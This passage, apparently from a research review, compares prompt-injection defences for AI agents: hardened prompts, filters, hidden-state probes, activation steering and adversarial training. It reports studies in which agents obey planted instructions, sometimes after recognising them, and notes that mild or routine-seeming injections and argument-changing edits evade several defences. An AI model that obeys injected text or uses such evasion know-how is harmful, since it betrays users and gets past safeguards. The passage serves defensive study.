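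Warnings in the prompt are more likely to have unequal effects, because they work only if the model follows them. Nguyen and colleagues tested a hardened prompt that marked out the user's task, told the model to follow nothing else and repeated the rule after every command's output. On five models, it cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. The largest drop, 68.6 percentage points, was on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the lowest remaining rate was 1.4%, on Qwen3 4B. (They had picked the most vulnerable tasks for this test, which is why the undefended average is so high.)

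The same prompt's effect on ordinary work varied by model. The share of user tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. For four of the five models, the hardened prompt was tried on only seven of the ten tasks, so the changes for different models are not all based on the same cases.

A hardened prompt tested in June 2026 also had uneven effects across models. It cut the attack success rate from 28% to 1% on a Qwen model and from 54% to 24% on a Llama model. The drop in percentage points was slightly larger on Llama, but successful attacks fell by about 96% on Qwen and only 56% on Llama.

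Paraphrasing, another defence in Nguyen and colleagues' test, rewrites outside text as neutral statements before the agent reads it. It reduced average attack success by 16.3 points but raised it by 2.5 on GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. Both increases could be due to chance, since each of these two models had at most 140 defended runs. Each of the five models did its own paraphrasing, so in a sense the defence differed between models. A model that mistakes an injection for part of the task may well preserve it when paraphrasing.

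*The Devil is in the Context* comes close to the comparison a buyer would want, because it tests the same defences on familiar and less familiar attacks across several models. But its defence results have the same problem. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, ran on the same model as the agent, so changing the agent's model also changed the filter's. PromptArmor cut the number of successful new attacks from 7 to 3 on GPT-5.6-Luna, from 10 to 2 on Llama 3.3 70B and from 18 to 5 on GPT-4o-mini, out of 40 each time. These counts are also too small to show that it protected one model better than another.

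MELON, which looks for injections by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, barely changed the attack success rate on the new cases for either model. The rate rose from 17.5% to 20% on GPT-5.6-Luna, a difference of one run, and fell from 25% to 20% on Llama, a difference of two. On the original cases, GPT-5.6-Luna had a 0% attack success rate with and without each defence, so those cases can't show whether one defence works better than another on that model.

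The effect of restricting an agent's actions can also depend on the model. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent, which checks each action against a list of what the user's task requires, to work with shell commands. Their version made no clear difference on four models, but attack success on Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, which is unexpected because the defence only removes options. They caution that these findings apply to their adaptation and not to Progent in general.

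### Possible causes

Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to injections. Across 16 models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If the relationship is linear, these scores account for about 8% of the variation in attack success. Within model families, the larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 32B was more vulnerable than Qwen2.5 14B, and GPT-5 was far more vulnerable than GPT-5 Nano.

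A more capable model may be better at recognising an attack, but it is also better at carrying one out, as Debenedetti and colleagues suggested for the 2024 models in AgentDojo. These effects may partly cancel out. Llama 3.2 3B probably started many attacks that it wasn't capable enough to finish. The judge found that injections influenced 29.9% of its runs, but only 16.2% contained traces of a completed attack. No experiment has measured the two effects separately.

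Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks also tended to follow more injected instructions, with a correlation of about 0.50. But for any one model, longer runs were no more likely to be compromised than shorter ones, which suggests that the number of steps is not itself the cause.

There is stronger evidence that post-training affects the result. Developers use this stage, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, to teach the model to follow instructions and resist misuse. Nguyen and colleagues compared two Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, which were trained further to resist injections. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the 70-billion-parameter one. The models in each pair shared a starting model, an agent program and a set of 400 cases, so the extra training probably caused the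 drop.

This result shows that training can produce differences as large as those seen between models, but it doesn't show that training caused the gap between, say, Claude and Qwen, which also differ in size, architecture and initial training data. Researchers could test the explanation by giving one pretrained model several kinds of post-training and attacking each version in the same way. The benefit of training may also depend on the attack. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks still succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model in 17.5% of runs, compared with 25% for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of three runs.

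The way each model receives its input could also matter. Model families use different tags, and some may separate the user's turns from tool results more clearly than others. Nguyen and colleagues had every model write its commands in the same plain-text format and still found large differences between models, so tool-call formats cannot be the only reason. But their models still used different tags, and none of these studies changed the tags while keeping the model the same, so this explanation remains untested.

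The agent program around the model (the harness) also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them with the same model and attack in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some drop was likely because they had selected only cases where the attack had already worked once. GPT-4o-mini also completed only 20.5% of user tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, so it may have failed to carry out the attacks for the same reasons it failed at the tasks.

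Which model is easier to attack may also depend on the harness. In the original program, GPT-4o-mini was much easier to attack than Claude Haiku 4.5. In Claude Code, however, 28.0% of the attacks that had succeeded against Haiku worked again, compared with 18.9% of those against GPT-4o-mini. This could be chance, since there were only 25 cases for Haiku.

Rahman and Kim's test of ChatGPT illustrates why the cause is hard to identify. Their reworded pages often worked on their own GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents, but all 48 attempts on the ChatGPT product failed. This is reasonable evidence that the product resisted these particular pages, because if the true success rate were 7%, 48 independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time.

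But ChatGPT may have differed from the test agents in its model, its standing instructions, its filters and the actions it could take, and any of these could have stopped the leak. A newer model might have detected the injected request, for example, or the product might have had no way to send the data. To find the cause, someone would need to run the product's model inside Rahman and Kim's test agent and then add the product's other protections one at a time.

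## What the models' hidden states show about the boundary

Outside researchers cannot inspect ChatGPT's internals to find out why a leak failed, but they can inspect an open-weight model's internals while it processes an injection. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. The hidden state at the last token before the reply can depend on all the text processed so far, so it may contain traces of an injection that do not appear in the reply.

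Researchers look for such traces with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant *b*. A fixed function turns this score, *w* · *h* + *b*, into a probability. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the language model. If the scores separate attacks from harmless text in new examples, the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two, though the model may not use it.

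Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold its developer chooses.

### A test that a probe can pass without detecting injections

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes as a fast first filter that sends suspicious tool results to a slower check. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open-weight models. In the usual training data, the attack examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the harmless examples are other moments in the same runs. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur in the run and how much text the agent has just read.

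To measure how much these differences matter, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result, without access to the words or the model. Its AUROC was 0.96–0.98 in applications in the training data and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, compared with 0.97–1.00 for the standard probes. A probe could therefore do well on this test without having learned anything about injections.

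They then made harder comparisons. The "clean twin" of an attack is the same moment of the same task with no injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice, such as a meeting moving to Friday, in the attack's conspicuous formatted block. In familiar applications, at the default threshold of 0.5, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. The probes did detect the injection to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.87 for attacks against clean twins, but they responded mostly to the moment and the formatting. A probe like this in the clerk's agent might flag most invoices because the agent had just opened a file.

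### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath fixed much of this by adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples (matched negatives). Clean twins occur at the same point as their attacks, and look-alikes share the attacks' formatting, so position and formatting no longer predict the label. Kale and Vishwanath also added other moments from clean runs, and attacks whose request appeared as plain text without the block. The table shows the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold.

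| Text | Familiar applications, standard | Familiar applications, matched | New applications, standard | New applications, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The reduction in false alarms came mainly from the training data. The same type of classifier, trained on the standard data, still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

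Each kind of matched negative mostly removed the shortcut it was designed for. In a separate comparison, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged. The fix for formatting carried over only partly to other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two different attack templates, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. A developer who uses this method has to guess which shortcuts a probe might learn and supply harmless examples of each.

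In new applications, the improved probe was better than the standard probe at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. It caught only 58% of these attacks because its scores were lower overall, which pushed many attacks below the 0.5 threshold. The standard probe caught 95%, but it also flagged 70% of the clean twins.

A better threshold would not solve the problem on every model. The next table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo attacks, with their formatted block, that each probe caught in new applications when its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean twins.

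| Model | Standard probe | Matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |

Matched negatives greatly improved the result on Gemma-4-31B but slightly hurt it on both Nemotron models. Kale and Vishwanath did not establish why. Some of the missed attacks were fairly harmless because the agent ignored them. With a threshold set on each new application's normal traffic, the Qwen3.5-9B agent had obeyed 8% of the attacks that the improved probe missed and 49% of those it caught. The Gemma-4-31B agent, however, had obeyed 7% of each group.

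A simple filter that counted words in the tool result, trained on the same data, ranked formatted attacks above their clean twins almost perfectly in new applications, but at the default threshold it flagged none of the plain-text attacks. Detection based on hidden states therefore carried over to a new application better than detection based on word counts.

None of these attacks was disguised as routine text. The plain-text versions are bare commands, such as an order to send money to an account. A processing note that mentions the payment in passing might be harder to detect. The results for familiar applications may also be inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application and a probe could learn to recognise that account.

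### Datasets left out of training

A new collection of attacks is also a distribution shift, just as a new application is. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on 13 public datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. To try to improve the probes, they also followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input, and applied the probes to the hidden state at the end of that instruction.

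Asking the model to label the input malicious or benign raised average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well on Llama and Gemma, so the AUROC gain came from asking for a classification at all. Naming the classes helped only in catching more attacks at a strict threshold.

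Even with this help, the probes caught few attacks at a usable false alarm rate. On one held-out collection of prompt injections, AUROC was nearly the same on all three models, between 0.89 and 0.91. But when David and Fomin allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 30.5% of the attacks on Llama, 21.7% on Gemma and 4.4% on Qwen. On another collection, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 0.5% of the attacks.

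David and Fomin also looked at why a probe trained on some datasets might fail on another. For each source of attacks, they subtracted the average hidden state of harmless messages from that of the attacks, which gave a direction pointing from harmless text towards that source's attacks. On Gemma, the directions for different sources were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After the classification instruction, the average was 0.90. Without the instruction, Gemma's hidden states had no single direction that represented "attack", so a boundary fitted to one source would be of little use for detecting attacks from another.

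On Llama and Qwen, a direction averaged over some sources worked well on the other sources without any added instruction. David and Fomin suggest that the instruction helps most where the directions start out scattered. This fits Gemma and Qwen but not Llama, where the single-position probe improved the most even though the directions agreed from the start. Their datasets consist of chat messages, many of them jailbreaks or plainly harmful requests, so the figures may not apply to text planted in an agent's files.

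### Whether an injection is there and whether it works

Most of these probes learn to detect whether an injection is present. A company cares more about the injections its agent would follow. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether detectors find those too. They adapted five methods that read a model's internals and ran them on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Language-model judges sorted the attacks by whether the model had followed the injected instructions.

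PIShield is a probe trained to separate injected from clean prompts. J-lens translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use, and a probe then checks those words for concepts related to attacks. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, and a role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the planted text resembles that of a system prompt. The exposure probe was trained to detect when an agent's latest tool result contains an injection. The table shows each method's AUROC for distinguishing injections from the same set of harmless inputs.

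| Method | Qwen, attack succeeded | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack succeeded | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore refuse, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and has more influence on the reply. If so, a company could deploy a detector that has an excellent score but mainly catches attacks its agent would have refused anyway.

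The experiment cannot establish this explanation, because the successful and failed attacks were different texts. Gupta and Tembey had also turned some failures into successes by adding a line that claimed authority, and a detector might respond to that line. These altered attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of 800 on Qwen. Qwen showed the same pattern, so the added line is unlikely to explain all of it. A probe's training target doesn't settle the matter either, because the exposure probe was trained only to detect whether an injection was present, yet it did better on the attacks that succeeded.

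### Steering a model away from planted instructions

A probe reads the hidden state without changing it, so it cannot show whether the trace it detects affects the agent's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and observing what the agent does. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) turns this test into a defence.

For each model, Russinovich built sets of closely matched conversations containing an injected instruction. The conversations varied in the instruction's claimed level of authority, its wording, the requested action and whether the surrounding context had delegated authority to it. Russinovich then averaged the model's hidden states over the injected words, separately for cases where the model followed the instruction and cases where it resisted. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *d*. Subtracting group averages beforehand keeps the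 topic of a conversation from influencing *d*.

A direction can correlate with following injections without causing it, so Russinovich required that subtracting *d* from the injected words make the model follow fewer injections and that adding it make the model follow more, while the agent remained able to act. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding *d* raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. Four of the five models met both requirements. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every injection in the test, so adding *d* could not increase the number.

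The second half matters because almost any large disturbance might stop an attack. Random directions of the same size produced attack success rates from 0% to 47.7% on the data used for fitting, but none raised attack success. One candidate direction separated held-out attacks cleanly but still failed the test. Attack success stayed at about 30% when Russinovich steered along it, so the direction apparently reflected the model's decision without influencing it.

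In use, CounterSteer replaces the hidden state *h* of every token in a tool result with

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ × (*h* − ασ*d*) / ‖*h* − ασ*d*‖.

Here σ is the typical spread of the fitting data along *d*, α sets the strength, and the bars denote a vector's length. The formula moves *h* away from *d* and then restores its original length. It applies at a few layers while the model reads, before the model begins to reply. No detector decides when to apply it, so an attacker has none to fool. The operator needs access to the model's internals, and also needs software that marks where each tool result starts and ends.

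Russinovich tested the defence on 180 AgentDojo cases. In this table and the next, benign utility is a percentage of the same model's score without a defence.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
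| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Llama's 100% means little, because even without a defence the model completed only 13 to 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks. On the other models, how much the defence harms performance depends on what the agent has to do with the text. When Russinovich put exam questions inside tool results, steering left gpt-oss-20b's score on arithmetic problems unchanged but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 81.0% to 70.2%. Making the model less likely to follow instructions in a text also made it somewhat harder for the model to think about that text.

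### Steering compared with filters

Russinovich ran several filters on the same 180 cases. Each table cell lists attack success, then benign utility. These runs are separate from those above, so the figures for gpt-oss-20b differ slightly.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer | 9.1% / 90.6% | 7.2% / 94.1% | 5.0% / 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% / 100% | 22.8% / 100% | 5.6% / 100% |
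| ProtectAI v2 | 3.4% / 47.2% | 8.9% / 54.9% | 4.4% / 92.3% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% / 58.2% | 0.6% / 62.7% | 0.6% / 92.3% |

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on all three models, but on gpt-oss-20b it deleted 56% of ordinary tool results, and ProtectAI v2 deleted 61%. On Llama, false alarms from the same filters did little harm because the agent completed so few tasks anyway.

Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on ordinary work. During attacks, however, it removed the whole poisoned message, including any data the user needed. As a result, the agent on gpt-oss-20b completed the user's task in only 31.1% of attacked cases, compared with 71.6% with CounterSteer. On the same model, AutoDojo's adaptive attacker succeeded 52.7% of the time against Prompt Guard 2, 17.5% against CounterSteer and 67.3% against no defence.

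CounterSteer therefore offered a better compromise than these filters on the two stronger models, but it did not have the best result on every measure. AGRI, a defence in which a probe triggers extra reasoning about the injection, had a 6.2% attack success rate and 78.0% benign utility on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen3-30B, it had a 10.0% attack success rate and lost no benign utility.

### The attacks that survive steering

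In the main test on gpt-oss-20b, 14 attacks succeeded despite CounterSteer. All 14 were among the 36 cases of delegated authority, in which the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions. CounterSteer cut the attack success rate from 39.0% to zero in the other 141 cases with a valid result, but only from 80.6% to 38.9% in the delegated cases.

Russinovich sorted the cases this way after looking at the failures, so the split calls for some caution, although the sorting used only the user's request. A plausible reason for the split is that the internal signal CounterSteer subtracts is weak or absent when the user has granted a document authority. In those cases, the model treats the text as instructions because the user asked it to, not because it has confused the file with the user.

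CounterSteer was also weak against planted text that changes one argument of a tool call the user wanted, such as the account number in the clerk's payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of such an attack on each of 18 cases with gpt-oss-20b, and at least one wording worked in 13 of them. For attacks meant to trigger a different tool call, a wording worked in only 3 of 18. Over all attempts, the argument attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with CounterSteer and 70.8% without it. Two other defences that don't change the model's weights did worse, failing in 17 and 18 of the 18 cases. The next section describes a retrained model that did much better.

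The wordings that worked included mild ones. A bland correction of a value did as well as the best imitation of a trusted speaker, succeeding in half of the attempts. Steering reduced the success of authority-styled attacks by 65–79% but that of a bare instruction by only 34%. The direction came from examples built around claims of authority, and it protected best against attacks that make such claims. This is the same weakness as in a filter trained on override phrases, except that here the boundary is inside the model. (How bad it is depends on the scoring. If only the attacker's exact text counts, the argument attacks worked in just one of the 18 cases.)

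The wordings a direction needs to cover also vary by model. On gpt-oss-20b, injections worked better the more authority they claimed. Gemma-4-31B was most vulnerable to firm wording, and in 72 attempts, text that openly replaced earlier instructions never made it change an argument. A direction fitted to override phrases would have missed the wording that worked best on Gemma-4-31B.

### Disguised attacks and the late layers

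*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the network an intervention can change whether a model follows an attack. Most of the work was on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The researchers prompted it to act as a company's customer service agent and sent it 300 messages, some of which were meant to make it abandon the role. When an attack succeeded, they repeated the run and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with the average from runs in which attacks had failed.

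A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless messages with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, starting with the first. The replacement, however, had little effect up to layer 18, while at layer 24 it turned about 90% of successful attacks into refusals. The early signal also depended heavily on spelling. A detector at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of attacks written with digits in place of similar-looking letters, while one at layer 24 caught all of them.

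Wen and colleagues then tried attacks disguised as role-play or split across several sentences. The hidden states from these attacks formed a separate cluster, which a probe could distinguish perfectly from those of undisguised attacks at every layer. But the replacement state taken from undisguised attacks still reversed 96.5% of the disguised ones at layer 30, compared with 42.1% for the average state from harmless messages and none for random noise of the same size.

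So a disguised attack can produce hidden states far from those of familiar attacks and still be stopped by the same intervention. It is less clear whether the model recognised the disguised attacks at any stage. The replacement state comes from runs that were about to end in a refusal, and inserting it so late may make the model refuse whatever it has just read.

The results for indirect injection were mixed. In 600 prompts with an instruction planted in a simulated search result, the replacement state calculated from resisted runs in the same set reversed 43.3% of successful attacks at the last layer, but a random vector reversed just as many. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the set's 300 different topics, which may have obscured the difference between obeying and resisting. In a smaller pilot, a state taken from the direct attacks reversed 95.5% of 44 successful indirect ones. The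 pilot used different prompts, so the two percentages are not comparable.

The effect disappeared with agents. A probe on Mistral 7B perfectly separated tool results that contained an injection from those that didn't, as early as the first layer. A probe for whether the agent would obey the injection reached an AUROC of only 0.72 on one agent benchmark and 0.54 on AgentDojo, where only 10 of 24 attacks had succeeded. Replacing a single token's state did no better than random noise at any layer. Wen and colleagues think an agent's decision is spread over the many tokens it writes between reading the injection and acting on it. CounterSteer, which did work on agents, edits every token of the tool result.

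### Missing, misplaced or unused

An agent that obeys a disguised injection might have no internal boundary between the injection and a legitimate instruction, a boundary in the wrong place, or a correct one that doesn't control its behaviour. There is some evidence for all three faults, and each would need a different fix.

The clearest evidence that models can detect the boundary without using it comes from agents that notice an attack and carry on. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues in which Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to avoid it in 47.0% of 634 injected turns that a probe had flagged. Rahman and Kim's GPT-4o-mini may have had the same fault, since it found every planted request when used as a detector but leaked the secret when used as an agent. A high AUROC for the presence of an injection is much weaker evidence, because when the tool results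 being compared differ in length as well as content, the probe may be detecting the length.

The standard probe raises false alarms on look-alikes because its boundary is in the wrong place. Kale and Vishwanath moved the boundary by changing only the training data, so the hidden states must already have contained better information than the standard probe used. CounterSteer's weakness against mild wording could have a similar cause, in which case fitting its direction on more varied examples should help.

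CounterSteer may not help against attacks that change an argument in a tool call, because the boundary could be missing from the place it edits. Russinovich trained probes on the planted text to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would adopt the attacker's value, and they did little better than chance (AUROC 0.527). When the model was writing the value into its tool call, the AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.903. Between those two points, the model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then treated it as true. Steering while the model wrote made no clear difference, with 4 of 65 attacks succeeding instead of 5, perhaps because the outcome was already settled by then. A more complex probe might still find an earlier trace, since linear probes can miss information stored in a complicated form.

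The question remains open for the processing note on the clerk's invoice. To settle it, researchers could write the same harmful request as an override and as a routine step, add a version that the company had authorised, and read one agent's hidden states on all three. If a probe trained on overrides detected the routine attack but the agent obeyed anyway, the agent would have a boundary that it wasn't using. If only a probe retrained on routine examples could distinguish the attack from the authorised version, and could still do so in a new application, the original probe's boundary would have been in the wrong place. If no probe could distinguish them, the agent may need information that the text does not contain.

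## Whether training on more varied attacks closes the gap

If a defence misses processing notes because its training attacks were nearly all overrides, its developer can add processing notes to the training data. Writing enough of them by hand is slow, so developers use adversarial training. An automated attacker tries many injections on the agent before release, and the developer saves the ones that work and trains the agent to finish the user's task despite them. The developer then has to test the agent on attacks it has not seen, because the agent may only have memorised the saved ones. The most demanding test uses a held-out attack family, a type of attack that the developer kept out of training and tuning.

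The automated attacker is often a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward when the agent obeys its injection, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of injection that were rewarded. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker with the most successes does not necessarily supply the best training data.

### A more successful attacker and a weaker defence

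Two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were run against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. Each model was then trained on each collection of successful attacks in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no injection was present. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and was rewarded only when it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

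The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three attacks that were not in the training data. One was fixed and imitated the model's chat format. The other two, TAP and Genetic, were adaptive and could make about 250 attempts per case. The table shows the highest of the three attack success rates. Its last column is for a collection that He and colleagues made with their own attacker.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
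|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the training cases and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the worst attack succeeded in 19 of the 40 test cases for the model trained on PISmith's injections, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

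PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defence in both Llama comparisons, but only by one case in one and two in the other, and the two Llama collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671). In the remaining comparison, PISmith's attacks produced the stronger defence by one case. So although the pattern held in three of the four setups, most of the evidence comes from one of them. The evidence suggests that a larger collection does not necessarily produce a better defence, but not that size does any harm, since PIPETTE's Qwen collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections, and gave the lowest rates.

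### Variety of wording and variety of technique

He and colleagues think the older attackers reused the same techniques too often. If an attacker is rewarded only for succeeding, it can find one technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and use it in hundreds of cases. RL-Hammer and PISmith both reward variety, but in the text rather than the technique, so an attacker can earn that reward by changing capital letters, rephrasing a sentence or adding something irrelevant. An agent trained on a thousand such variants is still being trained to resist one technique.

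PIPETTE's attacker earns extra reward for using a new technique. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system condenses these descriptions into a short list of recurring techniques, and another language model grades how well the list explains each new injection. A successful injection earns the extra reward only if the list does not already explain it. The system updates the list during training, so a technique soon stops earning the extra reward. One technique on the list presents the attacker's request as ordinary workflow data, which makes it a kind of implicit injection.

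The same grading can estimate how much of an unseen attack a collection covers, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the chat-format attack on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the explanation, but He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human judgement and do not claim that poor coverage was the only cause. The collections also differ in size and in how the attackers sampled their injections. Training the same model on equal numbers of attacks from each collection would be a cleaner test.

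The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Training also rewards individual tokens that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it.

The next table compares the result with two other trained defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. SecOPD teaches a model to respond to an injected input as it would to a clean one. The fixed-attack figures are averages over five attacks, and the adaptive figures are for Genetic, the stronger of the two adaptive attackers.

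| Model and defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 47.3% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE looked equally good against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker beat SecOPD six times as often as PIPETTE. The adaptive figures come from only 40 cases, so the difference between Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE on Llama is five cases against one. The attacker was also a small model with four billion parameters, and a stronger one with more attempts might do better.

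PIPETTE's second check lets tool results supply data for a goal the user has authorised, so on its own it would not stop an invoice with the wrong account number.

### SecPO and its reference model

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) started from Meta-SecAlign's weakness against adaptive attackers. In their tests on text tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against it less than 3% of the time, but an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts succeeded about 90% of the time. They attributed this weakness to both the loss function and the attacks used to train Meta-SecAlign.

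SecAlign's loss, −log σ(β(*g* − *b*)), compares the model in training with the original model on the same injected input. The original model often obeys the injection, so the comparison holds the new model close to behaviour that the developer wants to remove. SecPO uses the same formula but gives the original model the clean input:

*g* = log [*p*(good response | injected input) / *p*₀(good response | clean input)].

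Here *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, and *b* is the same quantity for the bad response. The ideal reference would be a model that responds to an injected input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but the loss depends only on its probabilities, which the developer can get by running the original model on the clean input.

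For any single example, both losses update the model in the same direction and differ only in the strength of the update. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the original model, so SecAlign's loss gives every example a weight of σ(0), or 0.5. SecPO's loss gives each example a weight of σ(β*k*), where *k* measures how far the injection shifts the original model's preference towards the bad response. SecPO therefore gives more weight to injections that work. With β at 0.1, an injection that has no effect (*k* = 0) gets a weight of 0.5, while one with *k* = 40 gets about 0.98.

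To get stronger training attacks, Chen and colleagues had another language model try up to 240 versions of each injection against Llama-3.1-8B during its training, and used the most effective one. They then reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows attack success on the text tasks as they made one change at a time.

| Model and attacker | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger training attacks | SecPO loss as well |
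|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped on both models, and the gains carried over to agents although the training data contained no agent tasks. Given 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen3.6-27B and 8.8% against SecPO's. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 agent cases with strong fixed attacks, the attack success rates were 45.9% and 7.6%.

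Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD method twice, on datasets that differed only in their injections. Training on the stronger injections instead of the original ones cut attack success on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%. The stronger injections may also have been more varied, so this result doesn't show how much variety contributed.

### Two results for SecAlign

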